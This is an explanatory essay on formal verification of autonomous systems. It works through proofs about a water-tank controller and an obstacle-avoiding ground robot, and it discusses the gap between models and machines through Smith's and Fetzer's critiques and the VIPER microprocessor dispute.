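# Do formal proofs about models of autonomous systems make the deployed systems more trustworthy and understandable?

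## What a proof about a robot model says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or machine can and cannot do. Over roughly the past two decades, researchers have applied it to autonomous systems such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and household robots. It appeals to them because testing covers only a sample of the situations a system could face. A robot that avoids a thousand obstacles in tests may still hit the next one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) still uses the line to introduce the field.

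A proof covers every case of a *model*, which is a mathematical description of how the robot decides and moves and of what its surroundings may do. It does not cover the *implementation*, which is the software, electronics and body that people build and run. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, argued that such proofs can nonetheless increase trust in the robots people build. They introduced their method with a simpler example, a water tank, which is enough to show what a proof establishes.

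### The water tank

A controller sets the flow of water into or out of a tank that holds at most M litres and now contains x. It reads the level, picks a flow f, and keeps that flow until it runs again, at most ε (epsilon) seconds later. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens in any run. Here, it is that the level never exceeds M. To guarantee this, the model limits the controller only by requiring the inflow to be at most (M − x)/ε.

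Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 8 litres and its controller runs at least every 2 seconds. The tank has room for 2 more litres, and up to 2 seconds may pass before the next run, so the limit on the flow into the tank is 1 litre a second. If the controller sets the flow to that limit and next runs 2 seconds later, the level is exactly 10 litres. The limit is then (10 − 10)/2 = 0, so the controller can only hold the level or drain the tank. If it runs after 1 second instead, the level is 9 litres and the new limit is half a litre a second, which again cannot overfill the tank before the next run.

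In general, the level after t seconds is x + f·t, which is at most x + (M − x)·t/ε. Because t is never more than ε, this is at most M. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 10, 8 and 2. The model also doesn't specify which flow the controller picks, so the argument covers a program that fills the tank as fast as it can, one that saves pump energy, and one that picks at random below the limit.

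A real tank with this controller could overflow anyway. Here are four ways, with the same numbers:

- The sensor reads 8 litres when there are 9. The controller admits 1 litre a second, and 2 seconds later there are 11 litres in a 10-litre tank.
- Another task holds up the processor and the controller runs after 3 seconds instead of 2. The level reaches 11 again.
- At 10 litres the controller orders the inflow to stop, but the valve sticks open and water goes over the rim at once.
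- The programmer has typed a multiplication sign for a division sign. The program computes (10 − 8) × 2 and admits 4 litres a second, which fills the tank in half a second.

The proof is still correct, but it establishes only that the tank does not overflow if the reading is the true level, the controller is never late, the valve delivers the flow it was set to, and the program respects the limit. Each accident breaks one of these conditions. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) list much the same problems for real systems (faults, uncertain sensors, disturbed actuators, and physics that the modeller simplified) and write that "all bets are off" when the system no longer fits the model.

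### How the claim looks on paper

The tank is a *hybrid system*, a model that combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion given by differential equations. The flow changes abruptly when the controller runs, and the water rises smoothly in between. A computer-driven car has the same structure, since the computer picks an acceleration at intervals and the car keeps moving between them.

Safety claims about hybrid systems usually take the form P → [α]Q. Here α is the model, P describes the situations in which it may start, and Q is the safety property. The square brackets mean "after every run of", so the whole reads: if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. That may sound like a claim about the end of the story only. But a run may stop at any moment, so the claim covers the moments along the way as well. Mitsch and Platzer put the tank into this form. Taken apart,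 their formula is P → [(*decide* ; *wait*)∗] Q, with these parts:

- P is 0 ≤ x ≤ M, together with ε > 0.
- *Decide* is f := ∗, followed by the test ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (M − x)/ε).
- *Wait* is t := 0, followed by motion with x′ = f and t′ = 1, under the condition that t ≤ ε and x ≥ 0.
- Q is 0 ≤ x ≤ M.

P is the assumption that the tank starts between empty and full and that ε is positive. Each cycle first gives the flow f an arbitrary value (f := ∗). The test after the question mark then discards every run in which the tank would drain faster than 1 litre a second or fill faster than (M − x)/ε. Next, t := 0 resets a stopwatch. The level then changes at rate f and the stopwatch at rate 1, while the stopwatch shows no more than ε and the level is not below zero. The star after the round brackets repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

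Nearly every symbol in the formula is an assumption about the world. Under the equation x′ = f, the water rises exactly as fast as the controller ordered. Mitsch and Platzer call this idealised because it neglects disturbances in the pipes and the influence of the water level on the flow. The condition t ≤ ε rules out a late controller. The letter x stands for both the level that the controller reads and the level in the tank, which assumes a perfect sensor. Half of the conclusion, that the level never drops below zero, is a perfectly good assumption for water, but the modeller stipulated it rather than deriving it.

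The repetition makes the proof hard, because nobody can check an unlimited number of rounds one by one. The standard solution is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and after every round. Under the rule in Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the prover (human or machine) must show that the starting condition implies the invariant, that one round of the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety property. For the tank, the safety property 0 ≤ x ≤ M can itself serve as the invariant, and the one-line argument about x + f·t proves that a round preserves it.

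Often the safety property is too weak for this. Platzer's example is a ball dropped from height H, which should never bounce higher than H. A ball just under H and moving up fast will pass H, so knowing that the ball is currently below H is not enough. The proof needs a condition that relates height x to speed v, namely 2gx = 2gH − v², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This condition expresses conservation of energy. The automatic search for such conditions can fail, and then a person has to find them.

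### Theorem proving and model checking

There are two main techniques for establishing such a claim by computer. In *theorem proving*, a person and a program build a proof together from fixed rules of logic, and the program checks every step. For the tank, the resulting *machine-checked proof* covers all tank sizes, all positive values of ε and all of the infinitely many levels in between.

Mitsch and colleagues expect complicated proofs to need a good deal of human guidance, because hybrid systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about them. An algorithm can in principle always settle the arithmetic that remains at the end of such a proof, but this may take infeasibly long in practice. When an arithmetic goal cannot be proved, the attempt may still produce a counterexample with specific values, which points the engineer to a missing condition. A slip in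 the 2014 paper illustrates how strict the method is. Its running text says the water level changes at rate v, which stands for nothing in the tank, where it plainly means the flow f. A human reader can pass over this, but a theorem prover could not have finished the proof with v in place of f, since nothing limits v.

*Model checking* is closer to exhaustive testing. The program works through every state that the model can reach and checks whether the property fails in any of them. An engineer might fix the tank's size at 10 litres and count in whole litres and whole seconds, which leaves a few hundred states at most. The check then runs without human help, but its result holds only for a tank of that size, modelled in those steps. Each variable that the engineer adds also multiplies the number of states. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell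 and colleagues, 2019) cites a model of a domestic robot for which each safety property took about 10 gigabytes of memory to check. Some model checkers can handle probabilities, so they can calculate how likely an overflow is as well as whether one is possible. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a shift in robotics from checking existing models to using such tools to generate a controller from a specification. The guarantees for a controller generated this way still apply only to the model.

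Model checking is much more common than theorem proving in the robotics literature. Of the 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, although theorem proving has grown in recent years. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute the difference to usability: model checkers run automatically and are easy to explain to people without training in the field, while theorem provers are harder to master. But theorem proving produces a formal proof that a developer can show to a certification body.

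### What the proof itself rests on

A machine-checked proof depends on the correctness of the program that checked it. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold but is not itself proved, and designers of theorem provers try to keep it small. KeYmaera X, the successor of the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, has a soundness-critical core of under 2,000 lines of code, which contains the axioms of the logic and the machinery for applying them. Bugs in the much larger remainder, which includes the search for invariants and the user interface, cannot let a false theorem through, because the core must accept every step. Machine-checked proofs in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, confirm the soundness of the logic itself.

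However, the figure of 2,000 lines somewhat understates how much code has to be trusted. KeYmaera X calls Mathematica or Z3, outside programs many times its size, to answer questions of real arithmetic. Platzer describes a way to check certificates for the answers so that nobody has to trust these programs, but in practice it works only for problems of medium complexity.

A claim about a machine requires us to take more on trust than a claim about a model alone. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned a proved model of a slow ground robot into code running on the robot, and listed what a sceptic would still have to accept. The list includes the cores of two further provers (about 12,000 lines), a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the assumption that the robot's unproved software cannot overwrite the memory of the proved part.

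### From the model to the machine

Several layers lie between a formula and a tank of water, and each can depart from the one before it.

| Layer | In the tank | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The formula, with exact numbers and a free choice of flow | It omits something that matters |
| Source code | A program that computes one particular flow | It picks a flow that the model forbids |
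| Machine code | The instructions that a compiler makes from the program | The compiler has a bug, or rounding shifts a number past the limit |
| Hardware | Processor, level sensor, valve | It runs late, misreads or sticks |
| Physical world | Water, pipes and whatever happens around them | Pressure surges, or someone adds water with a hose |

An *implementation gap* is a difference between the model and the software meant to implement it, such as the mistyped division sign. A *modelling gap* is a difference between the model and the physical machine or its surroundings, such as the wrong sensor reading or the sticking valve. A late controller is an implementation gap if the code is slow and a modelling gap if the processor is slow. Carrying a proof from the top of the table to the bottom requires the *traceability assumption*, which is that the model allows everything the deployed machine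 does. Much of the disagreement about the 2014 argument is over how often that assumption is justified.

Engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*. In 1984, Barry Boehm described verification as asking "am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "am I building the right product?" (repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). NASA similarly defines verification as showing that a product meets its written requirements, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. Platzer applies the distinction to models, arguing that a proof shows that the model was built right, but somebody still has to show that it is the right model. He points out that renaming a bouncing-ball model "car" and proving it again makes no car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, since the proof assumes that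 the ball loses no energy when it bounces.

A more detailed model would still need to be justified. Evidence that a model matches the real machine must eventually come from measurements, tests or a runtime monitor, a program that checks for mismatches while the machine runs. Such evidence can sometimes justify a rough model. In *VeriPhy*'s model, the robot can change its speed instantly. No real robot can do this, but Bohrer and colleagues defend the simplification by noting that their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power.

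*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while *trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves it. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, sometimes with serious consequences. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Its gauge had stuck two and a half hours earlier, and the control room staff noticed nothing because they relied on alarms driven by that gauge. An independent switch should then have shut off the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) traces "a false sense of security" to the design, fitting and upkeep of the switch. Formal proof played no part in the accident,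 but a formally proved controller using the same gauge would also have kept admitting petrol, because the gauge showed that the tank still had room.

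## The case that a proof earns trust and explains behaviour

Mitsch and colleagues developed their argument for robots that drive on the ground, such as robotic lawn mowers and driverless cars. Manufacturers have to make sure that these robots are safe, both for their customers' sake and because they may be liable for accidents. In the 2014 paper, Mitsch and colleagues call it important to make the robots *scrutable*, meaning that people can find out what a robot will do and why. The word comes from SAsSy, a research project on "scrutable autonomous systems". The hope was that scrutable robots would raise fewer unrealistic expectations and earn more trust.

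On this view, a proof may increase trust in the robot that people build, and it makes the robot's behaviour easier to understand. The traceability assumption appears, in brackets, only with the claim about trust. The claim about understanding needs it too, because a formula explains what a robot does only if the robot follows it.

### A robot on a track

The example is a simpler relative of the robot in Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer's *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*. It drives on a straight track, has to stay within a given stretch, and shares the track with a moving obstacle. At least once every ε seconds, its controller takes one of three options:

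- It can brake at full power. This option is always open.
- It can pick any acceleration between full braking and full throttle, but only if the obstacle and the end of the stretch are far enough away.
- If the robot is standing still, it can stay where it is, with or without turning round.

The obstacle can move at any speed up to a limit V, and it can turn round whenever it stands still. The model does not require it to avoid the robot. Between decisions, the robot and the obstacle move according to differential equations, as the water did in the tank.

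The theorem covers a robot that starts inside its stretch and far enough from the obstacle to stop in time. In every run, the robot stays inside its stretch and never touches the obstacle while the robot is moving. The obstacle may still drive into the robot when the robot is standing still. No condition on the robot could prevent this, because the obstacle can move anywhere in the model.

### Premises and conclusion

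Written out, the argument about trust looks like this:

1. Everything the built robot does is something the model allows.
2. Nothing the model allows is unsafe.
3. Therefore, nothing the built robot does is unsafe.

Statement 1 is the traceability assumption and statement 2 is the theorem. The inference is valid and a computer has checked the theorem, so a sceptic who accepts the trusted base can dispute only the traceability assumption. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, go further and argue that the proof reduces the robot's safety to whether somebody chose the right physical model. Their claim leaves out the software, which can also depart from the model. But engineers can work on the physical model and the software separately, for instance by generating the code from the model, as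 *VeriPhy* does, or by checking the running robot against it, as *ModelPlex* does.

The freedom in the model makes the traceability assumption easier to satisfy. As with the tank, the theorem covers any program that keeps to the limits, even one that plans its route with a neural network, as long as it brakes when the model leaves no other option. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in an earlier version of the ground-robot paper that a manufacturer who later fits a better sensor or a faster algorithm will often need no new proof, because the old one covers the change.

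The conclusion is about trustworthiness. For the proof to produce trust as well, people need to know about it and have some reason to believe statement 1. The 2014 paper gives the theorem but no reason to believe statement 1, because it doesn't describe a physical robot. If statement 1 is false, the built robot may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

### Why reaching a goal is different

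The inference works because safety is a claim about every run. Suppose the model allows a hundred runs and the built robot performs only ten of them. If all hundred are safe, so are the ten. But the claim that a robot can reach its charging station means that at least one run gets there (⟨α⟩Q instead of [α]Q, in the notation of the water tank). That run may be one of the ninety that the robot never performs.

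The extreme case is a robot that starts at rest and always takes the option of staying put. The model allows this, so the theorem applies in full and the robot will never drive into anything, even though it does no useful work such as mowing a lawn.

For this reason, Mitsch and colleagues proved progress separately in the ground-robot paper. In the simplest case, the robot drives along an empty lane to a target region. They proved that at least one run enters the region and that no run overshoots it. A built robot that fits the model is therefore guaranteed not to overshoot the region, but it may be unable to reach it. The proof also requires the region to be long enough. A robot that approaches at 1 m/s, decides every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs a region more than 35 centimetres long, or it might drive through without stopping.

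They then changed the controller so that it must accelerate whenever it can do so without overshooting the target. For this version they proved that in *every* run the robot is standing in the region once a deadline has passed, provided the deadline leaves enough time to speed up, drive there, brake and react. This claim does carry over to a built robot, because a robot that never moves no longer fits the model. Engineers can therefore prove useful progress in a form that carries over, but they have to give up some of the freedom that made the traceability assumption easy to satisfy.

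The robot's progress also depends on how other traffic behaves. The proof that the robot can cross an intersection requires the obstacle to stay above a minimum speed, because otherwise it could stop in the middle and block the way forever.

### The safe distance

The controller may accelerate only if the obstacle is "far enough away". In the 2014 model, this means that the distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + V(ε + (v + Aε)/B)

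Here v is the robot's speed, B its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed, and ε the longest time between two decisions. The formula describes the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at its maximum for ε seconds before it can decide again, and then brakes. The obstacle approaches at top speed throughout.

The table compares two controllers for a robot that drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and accelerates at up to 1 m/s², with an obstacle that moves at up to 1 m/s. One controller decides every 0.1 seconds and the other every 0.5 seconds.

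| | ε = 0.1 s | ε = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the robot covers before it can brake | 0.21 m | 1.13 m |
| Its speed by then | 2.1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Its braking distance from that speed | 1.10 m | 1.56 m |
| Distance the obstacle covers in the meantime | 1.15 m | 1.75 m |
| Safe distance | 2.46 m | 4.44 m |

Mitsch and colleagues suggest reading this distance as the minimum range of the robot's sensors. A sensor that sees 3 metres is then enough for the quick controller at 2 m/s, but with the slow one the robot would have to keep to about 1.3 m/s. Doubling the strength of the brakes cuts the safe distance from 2.46 to 1.38 metres with the quick controller, and from 4.44 to 3.03 metres with the slow one. The slow controller with the stronger brakes still needs more room than the quick controller with the ordinary ones, so a designer who starts with the slow controller should probably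 speed it up first. But even a controller with no delay would need 2 metres with the ordinary brakes, so once the delay is below a tenth of a second, stronger brakes help more than a faster controller.

The same formula can describe where a finished robot may operate. If obstacles can move at 2 m/s instead of 1, the quick controller needs 3.61 metres, which is beyond the sensor's 3-metre range. The manufacturer would have to slow the robot or keep it away from places where people run.

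The formula also explains individual actions. Suppose a bystander sees the robot brake hard although the obstacle is still 2.2 metres away. In the model, the quick controller must brake fully at 2 m/s if the obstacle is closer than 2.46 metres. The bystander may well find this excessive, and in a car it would be uncomfortable. In the ground-robot paper, Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a refined version, which checks the acceleration the controller would actually use instead of assuming the maximum. With this version, the robot could brake half as hard at 2.2 metres.

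A second condition, the proof's invariant, is always true while the robot is moving. The ground-robot paper gives it as a distance of more than v²/(2B) + V·v/B, which is 2 metres at 2 m/s. (The 2014 paper prints the obstacle's current speed where the robot's speed v should be. That can't be right, because an obstacle standing still now may set off at full speed a moment later.) Finding the invariant was the most important manual step in the 2014 proof, and it required thorough knowledge of the robot.

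All of this supports the claim that a proof makes behaviour more understandable, at least for readers comfortable with formulas. But the 2014 paper reports no test of whether anyone understood the robot better.

### What counts as safe

Suppose the robot with the quick controller is exactly 2.46 metres from the obstacle and accelerates at full throttle. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 2.15 metres and the robot is moving at 2.1 m/s, so it has to brake. It stops 1.05 seconds after that, just as the gap closes to zero. The theorem holds because the robot did not touch anything while it was moving, although people in the obstacle, if it is a car, may not consider this outcome safe.

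Anyone proving that a robot is safe has to decide how to treat such cases. A requirement such as "the robot should not collide with obstacles" is good enough for a test plan, but a theorem prover needs a formula. The guiding idea in the ground-robot paper is that a safe robot is never to blame for a collision. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish four ways to make this precise. The last column of the table gives the distance each requires for the robot with the quick controller at 2 m/s.

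| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle | They never move | 1.31 m |
| Passive safety | It never hits anything while it is moving | They keep to a maximum speed | 2.46 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | They also have a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time | 3.21 m, if they brake at 2 m/s² and react within 0.5 s |
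| Passive orientation safety | It never hits anything in its field of view while it is moving, and can stop within that field | They keep to a maximum speed, and those out of view avoid the robot | 2.46 m to obstacles in view, and 1.31 m of visible path |

Static safety is the simplest to prove because only the robot moves, but it is of little use around people. Passive safety can be very restrictive. In one of the paper's examples, the robot drives through a doorway with the nearest obstacle 25 centimetres away. If nothing else moves, it can go at 0.61 m/s. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, it has to slow to 0.12 m/s. A robot with stronger brakes but a slower controller is not allowed to drive through if obstacles can move at 2 m/s.

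Passive safety can also be too lenient, because it allows a robot to stop where others can no longer avoid it, for example just behind a blind corner. Passive friendly safety rules this out by also requiring the robot to leave the obstacle enough distance to stop. The 2014 model is too generous here, because its obstacle can stop instantly and so can always avoid a collision. The ground-robot paper gives the obstacle realistic brakes and proves that it *can* stop in time. The proof shows only that the obstacle does so in at least one possible run, so it doesn't mean that a real driver will brake.

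Passive orientation safety makes a robot responsible only for what it can see. This suits roads, where a passively safe car would have to stop whenever another car came too close behind it, which makes matters worse. The robot must, however, always be able to stop before it leaves the area it has seen, which limits how sharply it can turn. A robot with a 60-degree field of view on a curve with a radius of 1 metre loses sight of its own path after about 1.05 metres. At 2 m/s it needs 1.31 metres to stop, so it has to slow down or take a wider curve.

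A proof can't settle which of these notions is right for a lawn mower or a delivery robot, because that depends partly on who should be blamed for an accident. But someone who buys a "provably safe" robot can at least look up which notion the manufacturer used.

### Imperfect sensors and brakes

The proofs described so far assume that the robot knows exactly where it is and how fast it is going, and that its brakes do what the controller orders. In the ground-robot paper, Mitsch and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time and proved passive safety again. Each kind of error increases the safe distance in its own way:

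- If the measured position can be wrong by some amount, the robot adds that amount to the distance. An error of up to 10 centimetres turns 2.46 metres into 2.56.
- If the measured speed can be wrong, the robot reckons with the highest speed that fits the reading. With an error of up to 0.2 m/s and a reading of 2 m/s, the distance is 2.80 metres.
- If the brakes can be weaker than ordered, the robot reckons with the weakest braking. If they may deliver only half their power, the distance is 4.61 metres.

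They also proved passive safety for obstacles that change speed between the robot's decisions, and for any number of obstacles with different speed limits.

These results weaken the objection that such proofs apply only to ideal machines, because they replace "the sensor is perfect" with "the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres", which a manufacturer can check and a good sensor may satisfy. The bounds are absolute, though, so if the error sometimes exceeds the bound an engineer picks, the guarantee becomes a probability. The proof about weak brakes also requires that some braking power always remains, so it doesn't cover total brake failure. The proof about wrong speed readings still assumes that the robot knows when it has stopped. The paper calls this assumption reasonable, and it probably is for most wheeled robots.

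### Hidden assumptions

That last assumption is explicit because the proof needs it. Mitsch and colleagues count making assumptions explicit as a main benefit of formal verification, because it lets people know before anyone builds the robot what they can expect of it and under which circumstances.

There is some evidence that this works in practice. Mitsch and colleagues report that their proofs revealed a missing margin for reaction time in the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method of obstacle avoidance from 1997. The safe-distance formula looks easy to work out by hand, but the algorithm allows any speed from which the robot could stop if it began to brake immediately. With the brakes in the example, that permits 2 m/s at one metre from a wall. The robot needs the whole metre to stop, so it hits the wall if it drives on for a tenth of a second before braking.

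In another example, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed an algorithm that controls the force a surgeon feels when guiding a robot during operations at the base of the skull. According to KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a page by the makers of the prover, they showed that the algorithm was in general unsafe and described exactly what could go wrong. They then used the same logic to develop a new algorithm and proved it safe for all possible inputs. The failed proof was at least as valuable as the successful one, and its value depended little on the traceability assumption, since an engineer can inspect a suspected flaw directly.

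These examples come from the people who develop the method. What a proof attempt can expose also depends on what the model includes. The attempt revealed the need for a reaction-time margin only because the model contained a delay. If the modellers had left out the delay as well, the proof would have succeeded with the shorter distance, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

### Proofs and tests

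A test runs one version of the software with one set of parameters. Testers might send an obstacle towards the robot at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s from ten different distances and never try the dangerous case, which could be an obstacle that turns round just as the robot starts to accelerate. The theorem covers that case and all others, for every robot speed and every value of B, A, V and ε. If the manufacturer fits weaker brakes, the testers have to start again, but the theorem still holds and the engineer only needs to put a new number into the formula.

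Tests can also leave the requirement vague. Mitsch and colleagues ask whether a slow bump counts as a collision. Two testers may answer differently and so disagree about whether the robot passed. With a proof, somebody has to define a collision in advance.

Tests cover more than proofs in one respect, because they use the real robot on a real floor, with its worn tyres and the glare from the window, whether or not anyone anticipated these conditions. Computer simulations, like proofs, can't do this because they work with a model. The ground-robot paper acknowledges this and treats the methods as complementary. If the brakes deliver less than B on a wet floor, a few test drives may well reveal it, but rerunning the proof will not.

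## The case that a proof about a model cannot vouch for a machine

If a floor is wet, the engineer knows to measure braking power because it is a variable in the formula. Sceptics about formal proof have worried more about factors the formula omits. They made most of their case between 1979 and 1989, in disputes over programs and chips rather than robots. Most of their arguments show that a proof cannot make anyone certain that a machine will work. One of them, if it succeeded, would also stop a proof from counting as evidence that the machine will work.

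### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not considered.

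In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the alarm. Designers start from a model of the part of the world that their system has to deal with. They use this model to write both the program and the *specification*, a formal description of what the program should achieve. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will meet the specification. If the model contains missiles but no moon, the program and the specification will both omit the moon, and the proof will still succeed. Because such a proof shows only that two descriptions agree, Smith wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

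A program and its specification can agree and both be wrong, even in plain arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors, and its specification is that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

Traffic lights provide other examples. Some detect waiting cars by their metal, so they tend to ignore bicycles. Smith once saw a light change while a slow tractor was halfway across, because the system's model of traffic had no vehicles that slow. The proof that a robot can cross an intersection assumes a minimum speed for other traffic, so it would not have covered that tractor either.

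Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification would have revealed the problem with the moon. That probably depends on what is specified. A specification that requires an alarm whenever the radar signal has a certain form gives nobody a reason to consider the moon. But proving that the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming requires the assumption that nothing else produces such a signal, and somebody who reads that assumption might think of the moon. Smith feared that designers would do what was easier and prove only that the system raises the voltage on some wire. The robot theorem is better in this respect than the programs Smith had in mind, because it is about distances and collisions, so the modellers had to write down their assumptions about obstacles.

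Smith saw some use in proofs, since the attempt to construct one often exposes bugs. But he called a proof "at best added insurance", because nobody would accept a program without trying it in its real setting. Mitsch and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, since their traceability assumption covers the relation between model and world. Smith's argument explains why they had to assume that relation.

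### Programs as physical causes

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that the limits of proof apply even inside the computer. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract procedure, with only the properties its definition gives it. A program running on a machine is part of a chain of physical causes, and people can learn what that chain does only by observing it. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof "is not even a theoretical possibility".

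The water tank's controller calculates (10 − 8)/2. No observation could change the fact that this equals 1, but whether a particular chip outputs 1 on a hot afternoon depends on how its circuits behave.

Some computer scientists had made claims that invited this attack. John McCarthy called a program "a mathematical object" and debugging "a mathematical disgrace" in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a text he says he had not presented since 1962. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. But his sentence included the words "in any given environment", which both critics and defenders tended to leave out.

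Ten computer scientists, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart (1989), called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* and denied that the field aimed at an absolute guarantee. In a reply printed below their letter, Fetzer denied having called verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He argued that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. That leaves little to disagree about except whether anybody had held this belief. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later expressed almost exactly Smith's view when she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight.

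Two replies try to show that Fetzer's conclusion can't be right even in principle. Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that every program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification with no requirements, and that the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is not strictly impossible, but such a proof has no practical use. Selmer Bringsjord, in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015), argues that Fetzer's position refutes itself, and compares Fetzer to someone who uses a rule of logic to argue that the same rule is invalid. Fetzer's argument does also depend on something physical, if only a reader's brain, but he can admit that his own argument is less than certain and still object when others advertise certainty.

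The logician Jon Barwise gives a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He accepts that the theorems are about models, and observes that this is true of all applied mathematics. An astronomer who calculates an orbit proves something about equations, and the result matches the planet's path only as closely as the equations fit the planet. This is no more a reason to distrust proofs about programs than it is to distrust astronomy. Barwise thinks models of computers are better than most, because people built the computers and know how they work. He is much less confident about models of a computer's surroundings and users. A good model of users might have to include their beliefs and desires, and he writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with that.

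### A chip with a proof

While philosophers argued about whether anyone really promised certainty, a British company was selling a chip on the strength of a proof. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, had designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. The designers described it at several levels, and wanted each level proved to agree with the one above. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University worked on these proofs with a theorem prover. By the time she published *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* in 1989, the work had got this far:

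| Level | What it describes | What anyone had established |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | What each instruction does to the memory and registers | This was the standard for the other levels |
| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | A machine-checked proof of agreement with the top level |
| Block model | The arithmetic unit, the memory and the traffic between them | Its behaviour under normal conditions, but not yet its agreement with the top level |
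| Gates | The individual logic circuits | A check by an exhaustive kind of simulation, but no formal proof |

The finished proof uses the same expression for the arithmetic unit in both of the levels it compares, so it would have succeeded even if the chip could not add. It also doesn't cover what happens when an operator resets the chip, because the top level leaves that out.

The advertising was less careful. One brochure offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another text stated that the gate-level design had been proven to conform to the specification, which Cohn thought could be called false. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such statements to mean that the design could not fail.

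Cohn's objection to the word "proof" was partly Fetzer's. A chip is a physical object and its designers' intentions are in their heads, so nobody can prove anything about either. A proof can only relate one description to another. Cohn also had evidence that these descriptions were only loosely tied to the chip. The verification work found minor errors in the top two levels of description that were absent from the finished chips. The manufacturer had started building before the Cambridge work began, apparently from different documents. Correcting such errors improves the descriptions but not the chips. Cohn considered the research vital, but she guessed that proofs of this kind had so far contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems.

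According to Hansard (1988), the government expected to have VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s. Charter Technologies held the licence to sell the technology, and Teknis, an Australian firm, was using it in a A$12 million system for railway signals and crossings. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a *Computer Weekly* report that Teknis was threatening the ministry and Charter with legal action for misrepresentation. Consultants working for NASA had concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", and the project's former chief scientist agreed.

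Charter eventually sued the ministry. In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that nobody had found an error in the design and that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard, 1991). He declined to say more because of "current legal proceedings". Charter went into liquidation (Hansard, *Charter Technologies liquidation*), and no court ever ruled on what "proof" had meant.

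In *The Fangs of the VIPER*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof" behind the dispute. Cohn counted only a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic as a proof, whereas the laboratory used "formal proof" in the title of its report on the gate-level check. In *Proof and the Computer*, MacKenzie (1996) traces the narrower notion to logic and the wider one, which requires only a rigorous argument, to mathematics.

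The VIPER affair is evidence of how easily a proof's conditions get lost, not of a proof failing in practice, since no VIPER chip is known to have failed. A formal theorem states its conditions before the implication arrow, where they are hard to miss, but Cohn noted that they easily drop out of informal summaries and advertisements. The bracketed traceability assumption in the 2014 paper is the kind of condition that an advertisement would leave out.

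### Building the machine to fit the model

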